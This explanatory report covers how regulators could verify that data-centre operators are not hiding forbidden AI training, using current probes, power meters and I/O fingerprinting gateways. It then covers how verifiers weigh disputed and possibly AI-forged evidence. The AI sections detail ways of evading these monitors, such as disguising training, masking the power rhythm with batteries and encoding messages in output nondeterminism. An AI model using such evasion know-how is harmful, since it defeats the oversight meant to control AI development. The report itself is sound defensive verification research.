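A regulator can learn which model answers the public by buying access to the service, but not what else the operator's chips are doing. The same data centre could be training a second, forbidden model, and the operator could leave that run out of its logs. But computing uses electricity and sends data through cables, and a verifier can measure both with its own instruments. The operator declares what its chips are doing, such as answering customers' questions with a named model, and the verifier checks whether its measurements fit the declaration.

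An operator can easily rewrite a log, but that does not change the current the verifier recorded. To produce a misleading measurement, the operator has to change what the chips do. This is a form of staging, and it usually slows the hidden work.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator controls the software that collects the chips' own power readings. The operator could therefore invent the readings, or replay those of a permitted job while running another. They instead use the verifier's own probe, placed outside the chip. Like any instrument on the inspected party's site, the probe needs seals and inspections.

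### Recognising training by its current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia GPU for data centres. The coil is a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, both in training and in use, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then trained a classifier to distinguish AI training, AI use and non-AI work. Training stands out mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, because that step mostly moves data in and out of memory. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

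They then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises and tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but it detected the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into ordinary use, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. A rule for detecting the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp added it specifically to catch this disguise. A verifier who trains a classifier on examples of cheating has to guess which disguises the operator will use.

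### Learning only the permitted work

Scher and Thiergart proposed a way around this problem. The verifier records what the permitted work looks like on the operator's chips, then flags anything that looks different. This method doesn't require examples of cheating. To evade it, an operator would have to make hidden training closely resemble the permitted work, which is harder than making it not look like training.

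Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200, with 23.4 hours of current from a Rogowski coil. The declared work consisted of reading prompts (prefill), writing answers (decode) and sitting idle. The method works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, which capture the frequencies in the current and its rise and fall.
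2. A program called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work only. It picks one of the 25 numbers and a cut-off value at random, separates the windows above it from those below, and repeats. A typical window takes many cuts to separate from its neighbours, while an unusual one stands alone after a few and gets a high score.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5 percent of their windows exceed.
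4. The monitor scores the latest five seconds once every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row that do not.

The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including windows where the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating it with declared work or running both at once. Kimpson measured most of these rates on recordings made while developing the method, so the results from a later test day are stronger evidence. On that day Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the declared work. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, which Kimpson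 counted as a detection.

The monitor raised one alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time, and the alarm came while it was idle. The chip spent those 28 minutes generating answers, with no alarms. By Kimpson's 95 percent bound, the true rate during that work could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

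An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, so an operator who ran an unannounced weather simulation would set it off too. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

The test covered one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than the Llama model in the FlashProve tests. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and the test left out the one that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and hidden training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. An operator who knew the detector would have to lower the score of undeclared work by only a few hundredths to make it look declared.

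### From one chip to ten thousand

One alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day, so 10,000 chips at that rate would raise about 27,000 a day. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 560 inspectors, twice as many as the IAEA had in 2021. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single alarm from a mostly idle chip. At the upper bound of the alarm rate for a chip generating answers, 10,000 chips would raise 1.5 million alarms a day.

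A verifier could reduce false alarms by looking for alarms on many chips at once, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. If the 27,000 daily false alarms were independent, about three would start in any ten seconds, whereas a hidden run on 1,000 chips might set off hundreds. But false alarms may also come in clusters, for example when the operator updates software on every machine in one evening. Nobody has yet tested this monitor on more than one chip.

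*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a verifier may need one sensor per chip for precise checks, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### The reference recording

The verifier has to make the reference recording on the operator's machines, while the operator controls the software. If the recording is wrong, the monitor can fail either obviously or without anyone noticing.

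A loud failure raises alarms on permitted work. For example, inspectors might record the chip while it writes answers but forget to record it while it is idle. When Kimpson tested this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. The monitor was useless, but the verifier would have known at once that something was wrong.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. Kimpson produced one without any cheating. The reference recording has two parts, one from which the monitor learns what declared work looks like and one used to set the alarm threshold. When idle time was in the second part but not the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so its alarm record looked slightly better than the working monitor's. Training that gets into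 the recording can cause the same failure, which gives a dishonest operator a motive to interfere with it.

A verifier who has not tested the monitor therefore learns little when it raises no alarm. One way to test it is to run a job that the verifier knows is training and see whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, and the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17 percent of windows, so a single test run would have exposed the faulty monitor. But passing such a test shows only that the monitor catches that kind of job. In another of Kimpson's experiments, a damaged monitor still caught ordinary training but missed a disguised run that looked more like the declared work. The test jobs therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as a cheating operator's jobs would.

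Recording on several days also helps. A reference made from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the run it came from.

None of this shows that the operator ran only permitted work while the verifier was recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, but concede that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that runs. Arms control has the same problem, because an inspector who identifies warheads by comparing them with a template must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

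*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making the reference on the verifier's own chips instead. The operator then no longer controls the recording, but the patterns in it must also hold on the operator's machines. One result suggests this may be difficult. When Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings, one labelled all of the declared prefill as training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised runs. Both teams had used the same type of GPU, but with different sampling rates and models.

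### Adding up the hours and the energy

A verifier can also ask how much computing took place and whether the declared jobs account for all of it. The simplest version counts the hours for which chips were switched on, and compares them with the hours the declared jobs should have needed:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do 10¹⁵ a second. At 40 percent efficiency, the run needs about 694,000 chip-hours. If the chips were on for a million chip-hours, the operator has 306,000 chip-hours to explain. But an honest operator whose software reached only 28 percent efficiency would have needed nearly a million. Efficiency ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it, so this method needs a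 good estimate of the efficiency the operator could have achieved.

Energy may seem a better measure, because every operation uses some:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter, using measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older GPU. The energy per operation varies. An operation with 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied. The verifier has to accept a reading that fits the highest-energy version of the declared work, so an operator who ran a lower-energy version can use the difference for hidden computing. The hidden operations that needed the least energy, which used 8-bit numbers, took only 0.51 picojoules each.

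Suppose the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The hidden work that the meter reading leaves room for, as a share of that capacity, is

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

where 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, such as the power of an idle chip. The remaining 58 percent of the chip's time is just enough for this, because the A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. A verifier with only the meter and a confirmed number format therefore cannot exclude hidden work of 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared format. That is the worst case, with every uncertainty at its most favourable for the cheat. In an actual trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity, so the true limit lies somewhere between the two.

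The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used, but only if it also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no available method can establish independently. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. If the hidden work also resembles the AI calculations that the team measured, rather than the least energy-intensive arithmetic possible, the bound falls to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of the overhead lowers it to 0.059. If this last figure held for many chips as well as for one, which the team has not shown, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips could still hide the work of 590.

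All these figures assume that the declared work took place. An operator who declares a large permitted job and spends the energy on a forbidden one would pass the energy check. The verifier has to rule this out separately, for instance by repeating parts of the job from the training record.

### The rhythm of a training run

A meter on a building's main cable may detect a rhythm in the chips' combined power use, though it cannot follow the current of individual chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and power drops by roughly 30 percent during each pause. Chips that answer customers' questions have no common rhythm because the questions arrive at different moments.

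Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and tested it on simulated data. They had no recordings from a real data centre. They took the simulated training from a model based on published measurements, but they built the simulated question answering themselves and have not checked it against real readings.

The rhythm drifts during a run, for example when a chip overheats and the others wait for it, so the detector has to follow it. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

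score = (strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames

When the threshold was set to falsely flag 1 percent of the simulated windows that contained no large training run, the test caught at least 96 percent of the runs that the operator had not tried to hide. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

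The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If a rhythm has frequency f and the meter averages over a time τ, the share of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

If power draw rises and falls once a second, a meter that averages over half a second records 64 percent of the swing. A meter that averages over a full second records none of it, because the high and low phases cancel out. A regulator who plans to use an existing electricity meter should first check its averaging period.

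The team tried eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only large variations in the amount of work per training step hid much from the detector. The most effective version hid 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day the detector still caught 87 percent of these runs, using a test designed to raise false alarms on 0.1 percent of honest days. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. A small language model needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality while hiding the rhythm, or 81 percent more after the team retuned the training. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

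One meter per building avoids the many alarms that 10,000 separate probes would produce. But the rhythm it detects can also come from large batches of permitted work or from permitted training of small models. An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each burst, which would keep the load on the main cable steady. Data centres may want such equipment anyway, to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

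### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of limited use if the operator cannot get the finished model out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for a data centre's outside connections that would let a verifier check all the traffic later without reading it. Nobody has built it yet. It would work like this:

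1. All traffic passes through the gateway. The gateway overwrites the technical fields of each packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier.
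3. The verifier stores the hashes, and the operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching questions and answers to a separate, secured facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the packets and compares the hashes.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model writes answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge on that hash, the operator has to produce both questions, and the facility has to regenerate the same 150 tokens.

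If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was. Storage is affordable even in the least efficient case, where every token has a separate hash. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the verifier would then have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of contents. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Computing one hash per group of packets would greatly reduce the number of hashes, though the operator would still have to keep all the contents. Grouping would also stop the verifier from working out a short answer by hashing every likely one.

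The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because rounding makes a model's output vary slightly, the facility has to accept small differences, and an operator could use them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 busy GPUs could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that produces exactly the same output every time would fix this, and some developers already have it.

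The gateway also does not stop an operator from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building, and the operator may need to send out only a short answer. The gateway covers only the connections that pass through it, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and radio transmitters.

Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder use of the network that needs no hashes. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of 128 and limit the speed of the connections between groups. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. By their calculation, training Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B in the usual way moves 131 gigabytes a second in and out of each group, while answering questions takes about 85 kilobytes a second. Even if special methods for slow connections cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, it would still be 13.1 megabytes a second, about 100 times the limit.

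Inspectors could check such a limit by examining the equipment and watching it with cameras. But loading the model into a group at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need a faster connection, which the inspectors would have to supervise. The limit would also do less to slow training in which the chips spend most of their time generating text for the model to learn from, since that work needs little communication between groups.

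### Which layers still rest on the operator's word

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups these methods into six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance largely on its own. The two layers that use outside instruments are network taps, which include the gateway, and analog sensors, which include the current probe and the power meter.

| Layer | What the verifier gets | What still rests on the operator |
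|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the chips' activity | Nearly everything, if the operator can tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Hashes or samples of the traffic | The explanation of the traffic, until someone re-runs the work |
| Analog sensors | Current, power or other physical readings | The declaration and, for some methods, the reference recording |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nothing, but someone has to know of the violation and dare to report it |
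| Interviews | Answers from staff | The honesty of staff, whom the operator may have coached |
| National intelligence | Information from spying and interception | Nothing, but other states may be unable to check it |

The chips' own security features depend most on the operator, because attestation can fail when the machine's owner attacks the hardware. Taps and sensors depend on the operator less, but they still check an account that the operator provides. A hash prevents the operator from later changing its account of the traffic, and a reading of electric current limits which accounts are plausible.

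To test that account, the verifier has to re-run some of the work in a facility that both sides trust. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a facility was one to six years away. Both the gateway design and the tighter limits that power readings can place on hidden computing depend on it. An operator who compromised the facility could defeat both checks, so a verifier who uses both should not multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

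*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so a treaty could start with them. But their effectiveness is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

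Probes, meters and gateways also cover only data centres the verifier knows about. To find the others, both reports propose tracking AI chips from the factory, with inspections and cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and an operator can spread a training run across many small sites.

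## Deciding a case when the evidence is disputed

A verifier usually decides a case on several exhibits. These often conflict, and the inspected party often disputes at least one of them.

Suppose the oil company reports that it captured all the gas from its new well. The pipeline operator's meter shows less gas arriving than the company says it sent, and a neighbour sends the regulator an infrared video of gas rising from the site. The company says AI generated the video. The regulator can drop the matter, send an inspector or impose a fine.

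### Combining exhibits

This example uses invented numbers. Before any exhibit arrives, the regulator puts the chance of a violation at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each exhibit is ten times likelier to reach the regulator if the company vented gas than if it did not. (This is the earlier measure of an exhibit's worth turned round, since these exhibits count against the company.) If the meter reading and the video are independent, the regulator multiplies the odds by 10 twice:

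1/19 × 10 × 10 = 100/19, a probability of 84 percent

Now replace the meter reading with a newspaper article whose only source is the neighbour's video. Once the video exists, the journalist is about equally likely to write the article whether or not the company vented gas, so the article multiplies the odds by 1. They stay at 10 to 19, a probability of 34 percent, and a dozen more articles would not change that. The general rule is

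joint worth = worth of the first exhibit × worth of the second, given that the first exists

Many exhibits are only partly independent of each other. Suppose two neighbours live beside the well, and each would send a video 50 times in 100 if the company vented gas and 5 times in 100 if it did not. But both are suing the company, and if one sends a false video, the other also sends one 30 times in 100. The second video then multiplies the odds that the company vented gas by 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7, instead of 10. Together the two videos raise the probability of venting to only 47 percent.

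There is also a limit to what any number of exhibits from one source can prove. Let f be the chance that somebody would forge the whole set against a compliant company. The set then has at least a chance f of appearing if the company complied, and at most a chance of 1 if it did not, so

joint worth ≤ 1/f

If f is 1 percent, fifty matching exhibits from one informant are worth at most 100, no more than the meter reading and the video together. Generative models raise f because forging fifty consistent exhibits now takes little more effort than forging one. A verifier should therefore look for a second source before collecting more exhibits from the first.

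The regulator also doesn't have to choose between accepting the disputed video and ignoring it. Suppose a genuine video would turn up 50 times in 100 if the company vented gas, and an innocent one (of steam, for instance) 5 times in 100 if it did not. Where no such video exists, somebody sends a forged one 20 times in 100. The video is then worth

(0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.60/0.24 = 2.5

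With the meter reading, that gives odds of 25 to 19, or 57 percent. The meter reading alone gives 34 percent.

### Missing a violation and accusing the innocent

A forged photograph of a working separator could lead the regulator to clear a guilty company, and a forged video of a gas plume could lead it to fine an innocent one. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* lists two dangers for courts: they may believe fabricated evidence, and parties may attack genuine evidence as fabricated. In compliance work, either danger can lead the regulator to wrongly clear or wrongly fine a company, depending on whether the evidence supports the company or incriminates it.

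The errors do different amounts of harm, and the harm depends on what the verifier does next. If F is the harm of acting against a compliant party and M is the harm of leaving a violator alone, acting makes sense when

chance of a violation > F ÷ (F + M)

If wrongly fining a company is four times as harmful as missing a violation, the regulator should be more than 80 percent sure that a violation occurred before imposing a fine. If a needless inspection is a tenth as harmful as a missed violation, the regulator needs to be only about 9 percent sure before inspecting. At 57 percent, it should inspect the company but not fine it.

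In a Florida case, the accuser may have supplied forged evidence. WFTV, an Orlando television station, reports that deputies arrested Melissa Sims on a battery charge and that she was ordered to have no contact with her former boyfriend. According to EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence*, the boyfriend then allegedly used AI to invent text messages from her, which led to her arrest for breaking a protective order. She spent a day or two in jail (the accounts differ) before prosecutors dropped the charges. Nobody has proved that he fabricated the messages. The independent sources for checking a text message are the phone company and the supposed sender's phone, which the accuser doesn't control.

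A competitor, a dismissed employee or a hostile state could plant evidence against an inspected party in the same way. The verifier should therefore check how it received incriminating evidence as carefully as it checks evidence that clears the party. An anonymous informant often cannot explain how they got the evidence without revealing who they are. The verifier can still use the tip to decide where to look, as long as it bases its finding on other evidence.

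An honest company can prepare for such an accusation, for example by sending the regulator a hash of its log every hour. Nobody can then say that it wrote the log in response to the video.

Showing that evidence was planted does not clear the company, because the pipeline operator's reading still stands. If the company forged its own photograph, the forgery is further evidence against it. Suppose 20 in 100 violators would forge a photograph, while 2 in 100 compliant companies that had lost theirs would do so. The forgery then multiplies the odds of a violation by 10. The regulator should also give less weight to everything else the company supplied.

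### Calling genuine evidence fake

A guilty party doesn't need to forge anything if it can persuade people that the genuine evidence is a forgery. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines evidence before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and says someone cloned the audio. The paper notes that such a claim can be useful in the proceedings even if the judges reject it.

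Experiments on the public suggest that false denials often work, at least against written reports. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, told people about a political scandal and showed some of them the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. In one of the studies, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also saw the denial. Denial helped politicians more than apologising or staying silent, and it also worked on supporters of the other party. It mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. A fact-check eliminated the benefit in another of the team's experiments.

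Video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that people can successfully dismiss genuine audiovisual evidence as fake. People may have become more suspicious of video between the two studies, but comparing separate experiments cannot establish that.

People may also judge a recording without examining it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a recording, posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief supposedly ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned AI. The others judged mainly by the source and their own politics. Their distrust was correct in this case, but the same habits would lead them to reject a genuine recording of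 a leader they supported.

None of this research tested inspectors or auditors, who can ask for more evidence before deciding and can estimate how much weight to give a denial. Guilty and innocent companies alike will say that an incriminating video is fake, so a denial alone multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1, which barely changes them. A company's response to a request for access is much stronger evidence. Suppose 10 in 100 compliant companies would refuse to let an inspector in the same day, compared with 70 in 100 violators. A refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.10 = 7, which raises the gas company's probability of violation from 57 percent to 90 percent. The ratio is lower where innocent parties also have strong reasons to refuse, as at a military base or a laboratory with trade secrets.

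A denial also becomes harder to believe as more independent exhibits match in detail. If the video and the pipeline operator's meter both indicate the same four hours on 14 March, the company has to explain how a forger knew which hours to choose.

### Treaty bodies look for a new exhibit

Treaty bodies can often avoid deciding whether a picture is authentic by asking the suspected state about the activity and then inspecting the site. Under the test-ban treaty, the suspected state has 48 hours to answer a request for clarification. Any member state can also request an on-site inspection, which needs the approval of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An accuser with one disputed satellite image would therefore find it much easier to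 get an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. Both councils can consider charging the costs to a state that abuses the procedure, which gives some protection against accusations based on planted evidence.

The test-ban inspections are not yet available because members cannot use the treaty's full powers until it takes effect, as Patton and Podvig point out in *Verification Without a Treaty*. They also stress that verification is political, and that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on relations at the time. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the 1980s, described satellite photographs as useful at best for identifying suspicious activity, after which someone still had to make a far more subjective judgment.

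Disputes are very hard to resolve if the accuser will not disclose its evidence. A state may withhold images to protect its spy satellites, but other states then cannot tell whether it has an authentic image, a forged one or none. An accuser can reduce the problem by showing the evidence to someone both sides accept, as the United States partly did for the Dutch investigators of MH17.

Patton and Podvig suggest that a state could also demonstrate its own compliance without waiting for a treaty or an accusation. It would publicly commit to a limit on its missiles and publish a cryptographically protected list of its silos. It would then open silos for satellites, much as Morić and Korda propose, but a public random number generator, rather than a treaty partner, would choose which ones.

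Openness can have a similar effect without any special procedure. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no inspections. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so because its military planning and purchasing are open to outside observers. They are less confident about Russia. To fake the American evidence, someone would have had to keep years of budgets, plans and contracts, written by many people in different institutions, consistent.

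### Regulators punish false statements

Regulators rely on penalties to deter lying in reports. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. The Clean Air Act also allows up to two years for false reports and for tampering with monitoring equipment. The official who certifies the oil company's methane report therefore risks prison if they know it is false. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

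A penalty deters a company that weighs costs against gains only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If venting saves $100,000 and the regulator catches one forged report in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to deter it. Better forgeries lower the chance of detection, so the regulator has to raise either the penalty or the number of checks.

Penalties for knowingly lying may also not apply to a company whose AI agent invented the readings without anyone noticing. Record-keeping rules avoid that problem. If a company is required to keep its flow meter's original records and cannot produce them, it has broken the rule whether or not gas escaped. The regulator doesn't need to prove that any records it received instead were forged.

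### Courts set a threshold for the dispute

Courts usually have to decide cases using the exhibits the parties bring. In US federal courts, Rule 901 requires the party that offers an exhibit to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. This standard is easy to meet, and testimony from a witness who recognises the scene can often be enough.

The federal committee that drafts the evidence rules has prepared a stricter test for alleged deepfakes but has not proposed adopting it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the draft, Rule 901(c). A party that claims an exhibit is AI-made must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the party offering the exhibit must show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

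In a lawsuit over the gas well, the company could not trigger this inquiry just by calling the video a deepfake, but it might by showing that the shadows do not fit the stated hour. The neighbour would then need something like the original file, because a witness who recognises the well would not ordinarily be enough. According to the committee's draft note, such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real video.

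Furman's report explains that courts can already restrain lawyers who try to make jurors distrust all evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a judgment after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured."

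The committee decided in May 2026 that the deepfake rule was not warranted for now, but kept the draft ready in case that changed. One reason was a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges reported dealing with the issue. That figure probably understates how common forgeries are, because people don't challenge forgeries they don't suspect. Erica Yew, a California judge quoted by EIN Presswire, believes that fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

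In Boston on 15 October 2026, the committee heard experts' views on the draft. The experts, who included representatives of OpenAI and Meta, warned that authenticating audio and video will become harder. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes the committee as apparently split. The panels also discussed Rule 707, a separate proposal that would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. It covers only material that the party offering it admits came from AI, so it would not help with a disputed video. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the judiciary's standing committee sent that proposal back for more study. Neither rule was in force by late October.

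The best-known decided case is Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California lawsuit dismissed over AI-made exhibits. EDRM, an organisation for electronic evidence specialists, quotes the court's order. Judge Victoria Kolakowski had one video of a witness that appeared to be genuine, which made the looping footage in two other videos more suspicious. At a hearing in June 2025, one of the plaintiffs said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or out of reach. The judge demanded the metadata and ordered the person who had taken the pictures and the people in them to appear in court. These steps worked without a deepfake detector, but the forgeries were crude. A better forger might have prepared consistent metadata, though producing the witnesses would still have been difficult.

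### Who should have to prove authenticity

Sometimes nobody can establish whether disputed evidence is genuine. *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* describes a hypothetical case in which a victim emails recordings of threatening voicemails to the police. The calls came from a blocked number, the victim no longer has the phone, and the defendant says the voice is a deepfake. Commercial software can clone a voice from as little as one minute of clear audio.

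Traditionally, whoever offers an exhibit must authenticate it. That party usually had the file first and could have kept the original. There is also a case for demanding more proof than courts do now. Delfino (2025), who proposed an alternative version of Rule 901(c), argues that testimony and metadata may not be enough to detect AI manipulation. But victims and whistleblowers rarely use cameras that sign their files, and guilty parties would have an incentive to object if every objection triggered a costly forensic examination.

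The US draft makes the challenger go first to discourage empty denials, but this is hard on a challenger who has only a copy of the file and may not be able to afford an expert. Ontario's proposal gives the challenger more help. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), the consultation version would exclude successfully challenged AI evidence unless the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. The Toronto Lawyers' Association responded that existing rules could already deal with such evidence.

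In compliance work, the rules could instead require the inspected party to prove its case regardless of who supplied the disputed evidence. That party runs the site, holds most of the records and often agreed to keep them in return for permission to operate. But if any video from a stranger could force a company to prove its innocence, a competitor could repeatedly burden it by submitting forgeries.

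The fairest general rule is to put the burden of proof on whoever could easily have secured better evidence before the dispute began. If the regulator told the oil company to use a camera that digitally signs its images and the company sent an unsigned photograph, the photograph should count for almost nothing in the company's favour. The neighbour had no such warning, so their video can justify an inspection even if nobody can authenticate it, but it should not be the only basis for a fine.

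That rule doesn't settle the voicemail case, because neither side could easily have prepared for it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so if the recordings are the only evidence, it should acquit the defendant. Police should first ask the phone company whether its records identify the blocked number, since neither the victim nor the defendant controls those records.

### Checks for each kind of exhibit

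The strongest check is not always available, and in a minor case it may cost more than the violation. If a verifier has to settle for the first check, it should seek support from an independent source before making a finding.

| Kind of exhibit | First check | Strongest check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Compare the stated time with the satellite's orbit | Get the operator's original and a second operator's image from about the same time | What happened between passes, and whether the objects are decoys |
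| Photograph or video from the ground | Ask for the original file and check any signature | Choose the place and moment, and require a signing camera | Whether someone staged the scene |
| Receipt or invoice | Compare its date and amount with other records | Get the matching record directly from the bank or the firm that issued it | Whether the other firm colluded |
| Sensor reading | Check the signature, time and sequence number | Test the sensor without warning and compare it with instruments the inspected party does not control | Whether a false signal entered before signing, if no other instrument measures the same thing |
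| Seal | Look for damage | Examine the seal itself and compare its unique marks with the record | What was in the container before sealing |
| Written log | Compare it with the hash received at the time | Check a random sample against outside records, then look in the log for events those records show | Events that no outsider recorded |
| AI training record | Check it against the hashes and settings the company committed to | Repeat randomly chosen segments of the training | Runs that nobody declared |
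| AI test result | Get the raw answers and re-run a sample | Run unseen questions on a model with a confirmed hash, on hardware the company cannot tamper with | Whether the public gets the same model |
| Power or network reading from a data centre | Run a known training job and see whether the monitor flags it | Re-run some of the declared work in a facility both sides trust | Computing at sites the verifier does not know about |
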